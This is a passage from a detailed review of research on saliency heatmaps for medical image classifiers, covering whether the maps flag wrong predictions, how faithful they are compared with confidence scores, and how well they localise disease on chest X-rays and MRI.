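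Within a single finding at a single site, DenseNet-121's enrichment separated right predictions from wrong ones better than chance in only 3 of the 20 finding-site pairs with enough cases to test. The transformer's enrichment did so in none of 23. Confidence did so in 14 of the 20 pairs for DenseNet-121 and 18 of the 23 for the transformer.

When the detector could learn from local labels, enrichment got a positive weight of 0.348 in Hanoi, but the gain for DenseNet-121's flags was only 0.009 (confidence interval −0.008 to 0.024). So even with the direction corrected, the experiment did not show that the map helped identify wrong flags.

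Confidence was also better than the heatmap for choosing which flags to act on. If the Hanoi hospitals kept only the more confident half of DenseNet-121's flags, the share of wrong flags would fall from 57% to 42%. Keeping the half with the most chest-centred maps would reduce it only to 50%. At the NIH, choosing flags by their maps would be slightly worse than keeping every flag.

### Missed findings

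The maps did better on negative decisions, where an error is a missed disease. For DenseNet-121, enrichment had an AUROC of 0.351 at the NIH, 0.300 at Stanford and 0.221 in Hanoi. Values this far below 0.5 mean that the score is informative in reverse. Missed findings had more chest-centred maps than correct negatives, so reversing the ranking in Hanoi would give 0.779.

Chapagai and colleagues interpret these as near misses, in which the network found real evidence of disease but not enough to cross the threshold. A near miss also has a small margin, so confidence already provides most of this information, with AUROCs from 0.697 to 0.842 for the same decisions. When the researchers moved the detector from the NIH without adjusting it, the maps again added almost nothing.

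Refitting the detector with local labels did help here. At Stanford, adding enrichment raised the AUROC for missed findings by 0.030 for DenseNet-121 and by 0.052 for the transformer, whose confidence was a poor guide (AUROC 0.585). In Hanoi, the gain for DenseNet-121 was 0.024. This is the study's most favourable evidence for heatmaps, but it comes from an exploratory analysis that the researchers added later. Enrichment's weight for DenseNet-121 was −0.50 at Stanford and −0.71 in Hanoi but only −0.01 at the NIH, so each hospital would need its own labelled cases to use the signal. The researchers argue that a hospital should use those labels to reset its thresholds instead. That seems right for the oedema cases at Stanford, where the network still ranked the X-rays fairly well and missed the disease mainly because the threshold was wrong.

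Clinicians could also misread the signal. When the network reports no disease, a chest-centred map is a warning sign, but many readers would probably find it reassuring because it suggests that the network looked in the right place. To use the map properly, they would have to interpret it one way when checking for missed findings and, at least in Hanoi, the opposite way when checking positive ones.

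### What enrichment cannot capture

Enrichment is a crude summary because a map gets the same value whether it highlights the diseased lung or the healthy one. The study therefore cannot rule out that finer features of the maps would help. The explanation methods often disagreed with one another, but the researchers did not test whether such disagreement predicts errors. They also did not run a reader study, in which radiologists could judge whether the tissue under a red patch is abnormal, which enrichment does not measure. Some of the apparent errors at the NIH may be correct predictions, because the labels there came from an automated reading of radiology reports, while those at the other two sites came from panels of radiologists.

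A heatmap's overlap with the lesion would be a more precise measure than its overlap with the chest. Zain, Mahamud and colleagues examined this in *Do deep chest X-ray classifiers explain where they look?* (2026), which includes an audit of false positives in the Hanoi data. According to Chapagai and colleagues, Zain's team concluded that overlap between a map and a radiologist's box should not count as evidence of a correct diagnosis. Overlap would also be impractical as a warning, because someone has to mark the lesion first, and by then they know whether the flag is right.

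*When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (Zhang, Lam and colleagues, 2026) examined heatmaps for very confident predictions by networks trained on Stanford X-rays and tested on X-rays from another hospital. DenseNet-121 predicted a collapsed lung with at least 90% probability in 26 cases, of which 18 were correct and 8 were incorrect. In 15 of the 18 correct cases, the Grad-CAM map was concentrated on the upper right lung field. The researchers could not distinguish the pattern in any of the 8 incorrect cases from this one by eye.

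A second signal would be most valuable for these errors, because the network was highly confident in all of them. The numbers are small, and the researchers call the evidence suggestive. They suspect the network learned a template from its training hospital, where collapsed lungs caused by right-sided procedures, such as catheter insertion, were overrepresented. If so, comparing maps across many patients helped them find a possible fault in the network, though no single patient's map would have exposed the error.

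They also found that when the network confidently missed a collapsed lung, the colour lay at the edges of the image. To be a useful warning, this pattern would have to distinguish missed cases from correct negatives, rather than from correct positives, and they did not report what the maps looked like when the network correctly found no collapse. A network that finds no evidence of disease may produce faint, scattered colour whether it is right or wrong, and rescaling would then make that colour bright.

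### Confidence is imperfect but hard to beat

Wrong predictions are hard to detect even without heatmaps. Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022), in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, compared nine confidence scores on six sets of medical images, including retinal photographs, breast ultrasound and chest X-rays. None of the other eight consistently beat the simplest, the softmax score, which is the probability that the network gives to its chosen class. The result held when the researchers repeated most of the comparison with two other network designs.

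Two of the scores used hidden activations. TrustScore measures how far an image's activations are from those of the nearest training image in the predicted class, and compares this with the distance to the nearest training image in any other class. ConfidNet is an extra network that uses the activations to estimate the probability that the main network gave the true class. TrustScore did well on some datasets but did clearly worse than softmax on pneumonia X-rays and kidney cells, where the classes overlapped more in the hidden layer.

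The softmax score can separate right predictions from wrong ones well even when its probabilities are badly wrong. Bernhardt and colleagues simulated two models that made the same predictions and ranked them in the same order of confidence, but the second always reported at least 90% confidence. The average gap between reported confidence and actual accuracy was 0.02 for the first model and 0.45 for the second. Both had an AUROC of 0.82 for failure detection, because AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence scores.

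Temperature scaling, a common correction that divides the network's raw scores by a constant, therefore cannot improve failure detection within a single two-way diagnosis. It can also make the displayed confidence scores more misleading. Zhang and colleagues fitted it at the training hospital and applied it at the new one. For a collapsed lung, ResNet-50's average confidence in its wrong predictions rose from 83% to 86%.

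*Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification* (2023) tested deliberate changes in the images, such as a move to a new clinic, which the 2022 comparison did not. Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger used chest X-rays, skin lesions, lung nodules and microscope images of cells. They removed the least confident cases one at a time, measured the error rate among the remaining cases at each step, and averaged it over all the steps, so lower is better. For chest X-rays with the softmax score, this average was 15.3% on familiar data and 23.1% on data from a new source. For types of skin lesion absent from the training data, it was 49.3%.

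No alternative beat softmax in every test. The best one overall averages the softmax score over several runs with random units switched off. It reduced the 23.1% to 22.1%, but did slightly worse than softmax on corrupted microscope images. ConfidNet did much worse than softmax on cell images from new batches, at 61.9% against 32.4%. Another score was the best for skin images from one clinic but fell behind for those from another. The value of these scores, like that of heatmaps, therefore depends on the hospital.

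The most recent large comparison is *Failure detection in biomedical image classification under realistic distribution shifts* by Steinmetz, Frouin and colleagues (2026). Chapagai and colleagues cite it for the same conclusion, that no score consistently outperforms simple baselines. Confidence is still not a good safeguard, since Bungert and colleagues judged the remaining rate of confident errors too high for clinical use in three of their four tasks. But a heatmap has to detect errors at least as well as confidence does, and the maps' failure is less surprising given that methods designed specifically to detect errors have also struggled to match it.

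### Studies that point the other way

Poudel and Veksler (2026), in *Trusting Right Predictions for Wrong Reasons*, report the clearest result in favour of heatmaps. They trained three networks to detect lung cancer on CT scans and explained the predictions with LIME. LIME highlighted regions mostly outside the lung in every misclassified case, and regions concentrated inside it in correct cases. If this were generally true, a clinician could catch errors by checking whether the highlighted regions are inside the lung.

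The evidence is thin, however. The dataset has 1,190 scans from one source, with a tenth set aside for testing. The three networks were right 94% to 99% of the time, so they made roughly a dozen errors in total. The study does not report how many correct predictions had maps with the colour outside the lung. Because errors are rare, even a small share could produce more false alarms than there are errors. The weakest network made about 7 errors and 112 correct predictions. If even 10% of its correct predictions had maps outside the lung, the rule would raise 11 false alarms for 7 real errors. The study also does not compare the maps with the networks' confidence, which might have identified the same cases.

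The much larger chest X-ray study also used LIME but found no such rule, and at Stanford the relation was reversed. CT and X-ray networks may differ, and Poudel and Veksler examined the highlighted regions in more detail than a single enrichment value allows. Their result is worth repeating with a few hundred errors and a confidence baseline.

Ademola and Bodhani (2026), in *Explainable AI for Chest X-Ray Diagnostics*, combined the quality of the heatmap explanation with the model's confidence to decide when to hand a case to a human. Chapagai and colleagues report that the gains were marginal, even though the test used only one dataset.

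Hidden activations may be more promising than the heatmaps made from them for telling right predictions from wrong ones. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) starts from the fact that confidence compresses hundreds of activations into one number. Suppose, to simplify, that a network has two activations in its last hidden layer and computes its score from the first alone. Images with activations of (3, 0) and (3, 9) then get the same confidence. If images of the predicted class nearly always have a second activation near 0, the second image is unusual and the network may well be wrong about it, but the confidence doesn't reflect this.

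Their method, CANARY, takes the activations of the last hidden layer and removes the 512 directions that vary most among correctly classified training images. It then measures the distance between what remains and the correctly classified training images of the predicted class. The detector combines this distance with the softmax score. It did at least as well as softmax alone in 382 of 385 combinations of a network with altered or unusual photographs. The researchers chose every setting using ordinary photographs, so this detector, unlike the enrichment detector, improved or held steady when the data changed.

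Shin and Kim also explain why most activation scores add so little. The strongest directions in the last hidden layer mostly separate one class from another, and the network's confidence already reflects that information. In their tests, measuring distance within the predicted class instead of across all classes improved the AUROC of the activation score alone by 5.6 percentage points. When they combined the score with softmax, the gain fell to about 0.2 points.

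CANARY helps more when confidence alone is worse at separating right predictions from wrong ones. For two versions of the same transformer, it raised AUROC by 0.0042 where confidence was weaker and by 0.0008 where it was stronger. Gains were largest on naturally unusual photographs. These experiments all used everyday images, so the result may not carry over to X-rays, where different diseases can look very similar. Bungert and colleagues found that some malignant skin lesions from a new clinic lay deep inside the benign cluster in the network's hidden layer. Such a case can look typical of the wrong class, though CANARY might still catch it by using directions that a plot of the main clusters leaves out.

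*ShiftGuard* (2026) found no benefit from a simpler distance measure on clean images. Confidence scores matched or beat both versions that used distance between activations on every ranking measure. When the researchers combined all three signals, they could not guarantee an error rate of at most 5% with 250 calibration images. This matters for hospitals, which may have few labelled cases and would have to use some of them to fit each additional signal.

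Another approach is to alter the image slightly and see whether the prediction changes. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, tested this with small rotations, blurring and similar changes on natural and medical images. On clean data, this check detected errors less well than softmax confidence in every family of networks. Kalita and Singh also prove that a small change can flip a prediction only if the gap between the top two class scores is small relative to how far the change moves the scores. That gap is itself a measure of confidence, so stability mostly gives the same information.

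Stability did help where something had corrupted the confidence score. When Kalita and Singh altered images to fool the network, stability separated altered from clean images with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.37 for softmax. That success was in recognising unusual inputs rather than ordinary mistakes. On a set of retinal scans, many wrong predictions were also stable, so a clinician who took stability as reassurance would have missed them.

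The distinction between unfamiliar inputs and wrong predictions also applies to explanations. Chapagai and colleagues cite earlier work that used explanations to detect unfamiliar inputs or a change in the data, including *GAIA* (Chen and colleagues, 2023) and *Explanation shift* (Mougan and colleagues, 2025). Their finding that maps changed between hospitals fits with this work. But a network can be right about an image from an unfamiliar scanner and wrong about an ordinary one. Bernhardt and colleagues found that methods known for detecting unfamiliar images did not necessarily detect errors on familiar ones.

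A hospital may also be able to spot risky images without an explanation. In *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-Ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, Halimi et al. (2026) summarised each X-ray by how its signal divides between coarse and fine detail, then grouped similar X-rays without labels. The network's errors were strongly concentrated in some groups. A hospital that found such a group could send those X-rays to a radiologist regardless of the heatmap.

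## Do the maps show what the network used?

A heatmap that doesn't expose wrong predictions could still show what the network used, since a network can rely on the right tissue and misclassify it. In medical tests so far, some maps picked out the influential parts of an image better than chance. But the results varied with the task, the network and the way researchers hid parts of the image, so a good result for one network is weak evidence about another.

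Researchers cannot check a map's faithfulness directly, because nobody knows in advance which pixels a trained network relies on. Instead, they either scramble the network and check whether the map changes, or hide parts of the image and check whether the network's score changes.

### Scrambling the network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced randomisation tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They computed a map for a trained network, then replaced the network's weights with random numbers one layer at a time, starting from the top, until nothing it had learned was left. After each step they computed the map again and measured how similar it was to the original. This took 17 steps for Inception v3, a network that recognises everyday objects. If a map hardly changes, it does not depend on what the network learned, so it cannot help anyone find faults in the network.

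They also ran the test on a network trained with shuffled image labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network can only guess on new images. If a map of a CT scan looked the same when the network had been trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, the map could not explain how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

Grad-CAM passed these tests, as did the plain gradient, which measures how much the score changes when each pixel changes slightly. Guided Backpropagation failed. It discards negative gradients as it works back through the network and produces crisp outlines of objects. Its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness without a neural network. On a chest X-ray, an edge detector would trace the ribs, the border of the heart and the rim of any mass,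 and a radiologist might well find those outlines convincing.

Passing the test shows only that the map depends on the weights in some way. Grad-CAM passes, yet the experiment with disconnected rows showed that it can colour areas that cannot affect the score. The result also depends on how similarity is measured. When the measure compared local patterns of brightness, Grad-CAM's maps for Inception v3 stayed about as close to the originals as Guided Backpropagation's did.

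Failing the test is not conclusive either. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) point out that some of the test images showed only a handwritten digit on an empty background, so a trained and an untrained network may both produce a map of the digit. They added a rectangle or a circle to some of these images, then trained one network to name the digit and another to identify the added shape. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the digit for the first network and the shape for the second, and both maps differed from those of an untrained network.

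Chest X-rays resemble the digits in this respect, because every film shows the same large organs in roughly the same place. That could partly explain why a method fails a randomisation test on them. Yona and Greenfeld also warn that a carefully designed version of the test may be so easy to pass that it can't separate good methods from bad ones.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that random noise scores very well on these checks, because two unrelated noise maps never look alike. They also showed that a faithful map should keep part of its pattern when only the upper layers change. In the earlier two-channel example, for instance, the activations are zero in two of the four cells, so those cells stay at zero in the class activation map whatever random weights replace 1 and −1. A test that rewards the largest change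 would penalise the map for this. Eigen-CAM and the raw average would not change at all when the class weights are randomised, because neither uses them.

Binder and colleagues then compared the methods by blurring parts of photographs. Guided Backpropagation clearly outperformed the plain gradient, although the randomisation tests had ranked the plain gradient higher. The researchers conclude that randomisation tests should not be used to rank methods.

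### Hiding parts of the image

In a deletion test, such as the one in *TrustNet*, researchers hide the image part by part, starting with the parts the heatmap ranks highest, and record the network's confidence at each step. If the map shows what the network used, confidence should fall early, so its average should be low. An insertion test starts from an empty image and restores the parts in the same order, so a higher average is better.

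Suppose an image has four patches and the network's confidence starts at 0.9. Hiding the patches one at a time in one order gives 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, for an average of 0.32 including the starting value. The reverse order gives 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1, for an average of 0.68. Confidence ends at 0.1 either way, so the average means little until researchers compare it with the average for a random order.

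A map that correctly highlights a shortcut, such as a hospital's marker, will also score well on the deletion test, so a good score does not show that the network's reasoning is medically sound.

Hiding a patch also means replacing it with something else, such as a black square. The breast scans used to train the network contain no such squares, so its confidence may fall because of the square rather than the missing tissue.

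The breast MRI study by Poolpol and colleagues shows how much this matters. They trained a transformer to classify 1,022 scans of single breasts as no lesion, benign or malignant, and tested seven heatmap methods on 116 scans they had set aside. They hid patches by painting them black, white or the darkest shade in the image, or by attention masking, which leaves the patches out of the transformer's calculation. The table gives average confidence in the deletion test, where lower is better.

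| Order of deletion | Black | Darkest shade | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

Gradient Attention Rollout, a class-specific version of attention rollout, narrowly beat Grad-CAM when patches were hidden in black, lost to it when they were hidden in white, and tied with it when they were hidden by attention masking. Poolpol and colleagues conclude that the ranking depends strongly on how the patches are hidden. But the two methods' confidence intervals overlap in all three cases, so the change in which one ranks first could be due to chance.

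The effect is clearer when the methods are compared with random order. With black patches, no method was convincingly better than random, but with attention masking the best two were much better. Researchers who had tried only black patches might have concluded that none of the maps were faithful.

### How far this supports Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM passed the randomisation tests and did best overall in the breast MRI study. With attention masking, it had the joint lowest deletion score and the highest insertion score (0.637, against 0.505 for random order). This is good evidence that patches with higher Grad-CAM values tended to have more influence on this network's score.

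The evidence is limited because much of Grad-CAM's advantage came from using a chosen class. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged the size of its values over the three classes, its deletion score rose to 0.475, about as poor as random order. A plain attention map, which ignores the class, did better at 0.407.

Although the method tied with Gradient Attention Rollout on the deletion test, the two produced noticeably different maps on scans without a lesion. A doctor could get two different impressions of the same decision, and the test would not show which map to prefer. The scores are also averages over many patients, so they don't show whether any one patient's map is reliable.

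The network was right only 57% of the time on a hard three-way task. A map can still faithfully show what an inaccurate network relies on. But Poolpol and colleagues caution that the ranking may not hold for stronger networks, and an evaluation on other MRI tasks suggests that their concern is justified.

### Sixteen methods on two clinical tasks

In *Guidelines and Evaluation of Clinical Explainable AI in Medical Image Analysis*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2022) evaluated 16 heatmap methods on two tasks, which were telling lower-grade from high-grade gliomas (a type of brain tumour) and detecting a torn meniscus (a piece of knee cartilage). They trained five networks for each task, changing only the random starting weights.

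In their deletion test, they subtracted the result for each map from the result for a randomly shuffled copy of it, so 0 is no better than random and higher is better. On the glioma task, Guided Backpropagation scored 0.53, LIME 0.51 and Grad-CAM 0.22. On the knee task, they tested 12 methods, not including Grad-CAM, and all scored between −0.05 and 0.00. The ranking on one task did not significantly predict the ranking on the other.

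Even on the same task, the scores varied between sets of networks. In an earlier paper on glioma grading, *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task* (Jin, Li and Hamarneh, 2022), Guided Backpropagation scored 0.21 on a similar test and LIME came first with 0.37. A method that did well in a published comparison could easily do poorly on a developer's own network.

To create a test with a known answer, Jin and colleagues also generated artificial brain scans in which the tumour's shape, round or irregular, indicated its grade. Each example had four types of MRI scan. The shape always matched the grade on T1C, a scan taken with a contrast dye, and matched it 70% of the time on a second type, FLAIR. To find out which scan the trained network relied on, they tested it on examples where the two scans showed different shapes. The network was right 99% of the time when T1C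 had the correct shape and never when only FLAIR did, so it relied on T1C.

A faithful map should therefore be bright inside the tumour on T1C. Guided Backpropagation was the best method, but it placed only 49% of its total value there on average. Grad-CAM placed 2% there, which its coarse grid may partly explain. Even with a finer grid, Grad-CAM could not show which of the four scan types the network used, because the network's first layer mixes them together and Grad-CAM works from a much later layer, giving one map for all four.

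The two kinds of test disagree again here, since Guided Backpropagation failed the randomisation tests but did best on these scans. This may be because the evidence in the scans was the tumour's outline. A method that traces outlines would find it whether or not the network relied on it. A test with only one known answer can't rule this out. The test should also include a second network, trained on the same kind of scans to use different evidence, to check that the map changes.

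Jin and colleagues also compared maps from correct and incorrect predictions. One method, Occlusion, slides a blank window over the scan. On the glioma task, its maps matched the tumour better when the prediction was right, with a median score of 0.55 against 0.24. But the two groups' scores overlapped widely, so a doctor could not have used them to tell which individual predictions were right. For Grad-CAM, the median was 0.04 in both groups. On the knee task, no method showed a significant difference.

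### Moving the colour onto the tumour

Developers can also train a network so that its heatmaps look better. Akter and colleagues tried this on 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients with one of three types of brain tumour. During training, they penalised the network when the Grad-CAM map of a flipped or cropped slice did not match the original slice's map after the same flip or crop. The training used no tumour outlines.

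The pointing game measured localisation by counting how often the heatmap's brightest pixel fell inside the tumour. Three tests measured faithfulness: insertion, deletion and one that removes whole regions at a time.

| Measure | Ordinary training | With the added penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93.6% | 94.9% |
| Pointing game | 27.2% | 36.0% |
| Share of the map's value inside the tumour | 11.2% | 18.0% |
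| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Region removal (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The maps moved towards the tumours, but one faithfulness score improved, one got worse and one stayed the same. The changes of 0.05 were also smaller than the spread of 0.06 to 0.07 between the five splits of the data. Results also differed between tumour types. For meningiomas, deletion improved from 0.69 to 0.41 while insertion worsened from 0.96 to 0.90.

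The dataset makes the better-looking maps harder to trust. Akter and colleagues cite earlier work showing that one can predict the tumour type from parts of these images outside the tumour, because the choice of slice and the surrounding anatomy indicate it. If the network relies on such cues, a faithful map should often peak outside the tumour, and a method that moves the peak inside could hide that reliance.

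Pituitary tumours are the most suspicious case. The ordinary network classified 95% of them correctly, yet the map's brightest pixel was inside the tumour in only 7% of cases. These tumours grow at the base of the brain, so the position of the slice may be enough to identify them. The deletion score for this type was excellent, at 0.07, but it doesn't establish that the map found what mattered. Akter and colleagues give no score for removing pixels in random order, and the network's confidence may have collapsed whatever they removed first.

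The study shows that a developer can't infer from a better pointing-game score that this kind of training has improved faithfulness. It covers only one dataset, one network design and one random seed, so the training might still improve faithfulness in other settings.

### Attention in models that answer questions

Newer medical systems often combine an image network with a language model, so a doctor can ask whether an X-ray shows an enlarged heart and get a written answer. People often display the attention in these vision-language models as a heatmap. In *Attention Without Grounding*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) checked whether the image patches with the most attention were the ones that affected the answer.

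They divided each chest X-ray into a grid of patches, 16 by 16 for most models. They covered one patch at a time with grey and recorded how far the model's preference for its answer dropped. They calculated the rank correlation between the drop for each patch and the attention on it. A value of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and 0 means no relation.

The correlation was −0.098 for the basic version of MedGemma-4B, a medical model from Google, and −0.050 and −0.168 for two fine-tuned versions. It was −0.117 for the general-purpose model Qwen3-VL. All four confidence intervals were below zero. A fifth model, LLaVA-RAD, had a correlation of +0.137, but it gave the same answer without the X-ray 99.1% of the time, so the image had almost no influence on its answers for a map to explain.

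These correlations are weak, and on a second set of X-rays the values for the three MedGemma versions were slightly positive, between 0.053 and 0.061. The results suggest that attention was close to useless for finding the patches that mattered, not that doctors should look at the patches with the least attention.

Covering one patch at a time can also miss areas that the model uses. If an X-ray shows fluid on both sides and either side is enough for the answer, covering one side changes nothing, even though the model uses both. This could lower the correlation for a faithful map, but it would not easily explain why the areas that radiologists had marked received no more attention than random ones. For the basic MedGemma, a radiologist's box received 3.7% of the thresholded attention, while a box placed at random far away received 5.2%.

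As a control, Sadanandan and Behzadan ran Grad-CAM on two ordinary X-ray classifiers. The maps from both classifiers matched radiologists' outlines of the disease significantly better than shuffled maps did, so the localisation measures can detect a real signal. This supports the finding that the language models' maps were poorly placed, but the difference between the classifiers and the language models is less clear than the paper suggests. The brightest point of DenseNet-121's map fell inside the outline in 37.5% of cases, 12.5 percentage points above the rate for its shuffled maps. For one fine-tuned MedGemma, using a map that combined attention with gradients, the rate was 39.7%, 17.1 points above that for its shuffled maps.

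The control is also weaker evidence for faithfulness than for localisation. The study reports no correlation between the maps and the effects of covering patches for either classifier. DenseNet-121 did pass an insertion test, scoring 0.690 against 0.666 for random order. The difference is statistically clear but small, and a doctor who saw the map would probably assume a much closer link between the colours and the diagnosis.

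Another experiment tested directly, without heatmaps, whether CheXagent, a model specialised in chest X-rays, relies on the disease. The researchers covered the area that radiologists had marked and compared the effect with covering a random area of the same size. Covering the marked area had a much larger effect on one dataset, but there was no clear difference on the other, which came from a different hospital.

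### What the mathematics rules out

Better tests may help researchers choose between methods, but some popular methods have limits that no test can remove. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved this for a family that includes SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Both divide the difference in score between an image and one or more reference images, such as an all-black one, among the pixels. The theorem makes these assumptions:

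- The method is complete, which means that the pixel values add up to the model's score minus its average score on the reference images.
- The method is linear. If a model is a sum of separate functions, one per pixel, then each pixel's value depends only on its own function.
- Pixels can vary continuously, and the reference images include values outside the small range that the user is asking about.
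- The family of possible models is flexible enough to combine any behaviour within that range with simple straight-line behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size usually satisfy this.

Suppose a user wants to know whether a network's score changes when a watermark on an X-ray becomes slightly brighter. The user sets a rule, such as "if the watermark's value is above 0.2, the network depends on it". Let sensitivity be the rule's guaranteed chance of catching a network that depends on the watermark, and specificity its guaranteed chance of clearing one that doesn't. The theorem states that

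specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

If a rule for reading the map is guaranteed to identify 90% of the dependent networks, it can be guaranteed to correctly identify at most 10% of the others as not dependent. Calling 90% of all networks dependent at random, without looking at the map, would work equally well.

A value that satisfies completeness describes the difference from a distant reference, so it may not show what a user wants to know about a small change to the input. Suppose a model's only input is a watermark's brightness, which is 0.5 in the X-ray and 0 in the reference image. Completeness requires the value assigned to this input to equal the score at 0.5 minus the score at 0. If three models all score 0 at brightness 0 and 1 at brightness 0.5, the assigned value is 1 in each. Yet slightly brightening the watermark from 0.5 could leave the first model's score unchanged, raise the second's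 steeply and lower the third's steeply.

The theorem weakens a common argument for explanations, that they must be reliable because their values add up to the score. It does not apply to Grad-CAM, which discards negative values and so isn't complete. It also doesn't cover linear models, so it does not undermine what a class activation map shows about the last layer.

Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether real networks behave better than this worst case by training ten networks on each of eight datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients predicted how a small change in one input would affect the score only about as well as guessing would. On images, the plain gradient and LIME were also close to guessing. The image tests concerned single pixels, though, and the methods might do better on whole regions, which are what a radiologist would ask about.

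They propose testing the network directly for a specific feature. To learn whether it uses the watermark, a developer can change the watermark many times, leave everything else alone and record the score each time. This takes more computing than drawing one map and tests only the chosen feature, but that is usually enough for a hospital worried about a particular marker.

Medical images are also difficult because signs of disease and treatment often occur together. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for separate features can fail even for very simple functions if one group of features is correlated. It scores groups of features instead, which suits images better than scoring each pixel alone.

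Two networks can be equally accurate but rely on different features. One might detect a collapsed lung from the lung's edge, and the other from the chest drain. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of such features can be faithful to each network, stable between them and complete, meaning it always decides which feature matters more. Averaging over many networks makes the ranking stable but treats the drain and the lung's edge as tied. A hospital that uses one fixed network would do better to give up stability, because it needs to know whether its own network relies on the drain.

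## Do the maps land on the disease, and do they expose wrong cues?

Heatmaps often land on large, compact findings and often miss small or irregular ones. So far they have been most useful for helping researchers discover that a network relied on something other than the disease. But in the best-known cases the researchers also had other evidence, and maps have done poorly in tests where the user did not know which wrong cue to look for.

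### Scoring a map's location

Three measures of localisation are common. The pointing game's hit rate is the share of images in which the map's brightest pixel falls inside the marked region. The second measure is the share of the map's total value that falls inside that region. Akter and colleagues used both on brain tumours. The third is overlap, also called intersection over union, which keeps only the map's pixels above a threshold and divides the area that this patch shares with the marked region by the total area the two cover together. All three compare the map with the experts' marks, so none of them measures faithfulness.

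Suppose an X-ray is divided into 100 squares and a nodule covers 4 of them. A 16-square patch that includes the whole nodule has an overlap of 4/16, or 0.25. A patch of the same size inside an enlarged heart covering 25 squares has an overlap of 16/25, or 0.64. A point placed at random would hit the nodule 4% of the time and the heart 25% of the time. A high score for the heart is therefore weaker evidence that the map marks the right place.

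### How well the maps find disease

Diseases tend to occur in certain places, so a map can score well at locating disease even if it is the same for every patient. Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) built such a map as a baseline in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, by averaging all the regions that experts had marked in the training and validation images. They compared it with eight heatmap methods on X-rays showing collapsed lungs or pneumonia.

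They scored the maps by the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of coloured pixels that are diseased, and recall is the share of diseased pixels that are coloured. The area summarises both across all thresholds for counting a pixel as coloured, and a perfect score is 1.

| Source of the map | Collapsed lung | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst heatmap method (Smooth Integrated Gradients) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
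| The same average map for every patient | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Best heatmap method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

XRAI, which scores whole segments of the image instead of single pixels, was the only method to beat the average map on both tasks. Grad-CAM was statistically no different from it for collapsed lungs and did worse for pneumonia. To find pneumonia, a doctor would do better with a network trained to locate it, as Arun and colleagues recommend. But that network's output would not explain the decision of a separate diagnostic network.

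Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, compared seven methods with radiologists. Two radiologists marked the true regions for ten findings, and three others marked the same images to provide a human benchmark. Grad-CAM was generally the best method, but its hit rate was about 29% lower than the benchmark radiologists' on average. The gap was largest for lung lesions, at 66%, and tended to be wider for small findings and those with complex shapes. Grad-CAM's regions overlapped the true regions more than the benchmark radiologists' did for two findings, consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material) and atelectasis (partial collapse of the lung). The radiologists often disagreed about the boundaries of a finding, so low overlap can be partly due to uncertainty about the true region.

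These figures probably overstate the quality of the maps a hospital would see. Saporta and colleagues averaged the maps of an ensemble of networks, and a single network's maps had lower overlap for all ten findings. The study also left out X-rays where the finding was absent, so the benchmark provides little evidence about false alarms.

The network detected support devices, such as pacemakers and tubes, very well, with an AUROC of 0.97, yet the brightest pixel of its map fell on a device only 36% of the time. The radiologists managed more than 90%. This result is especially relevant to shortcuts because one of these devices, the chest drain, is a well-known shortcut for detecting a collapsed lung. If maps often miss tubes when the network's task is to find them, they could easily miss a tube that a network uses as a shortcut.

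*Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (2026) makes the comparison with chance stricter by testing each predicted box against boxes of the same size placed elsewhere, so a prediction gets no credit for being large. The predictions beat this control for only a minority of findings. The study also applies the test to radiologists' boxes, because if radiologists failed too, the test would measure the difficulty of the task rather than the quality of the maps.

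A heatmap may localise a disease poorly because the network relies on a shortcut, which the map shows correctly, or because the network uses the disease but the map is wrong. The developer should fix the network in the first case and distrust the map in the second. The localisation score is low in both cases, and Saporta and colleagues could not tell which applied to their maps.

### Stability

A clinician would expect a map to stay much the same when a vendor retrains a network on the same data. Arun and colleagues trained the same design twice from different random starting weights and compared the maps using structural similarity, where 1 means identical and 0 means no shared structure. For collapsed lungs, only two of the eight methods scored above 0.5. XRAI scored 0.64, while SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the image, scored 0.18. Grad-CAM scored below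 0.5 for collapsed lungs but above it for pneumonia. By comparison, two networks trained to outline the collapsed lung scored 0.98.

Maps can also be stable for reasons unrelated to what the network learned. XRAI was the most stable method and located disease best, but it failed the randomisation test on both tasks, so much of its maps' form may come from the image. Venkatesh, Mutasa and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-Based Saliency Maps Are Not Trustworthy Visual Explanations*, applied similar criteria to musculoskeletal images. XRAI passed the randomisation test there, but again no method met all four criteria.

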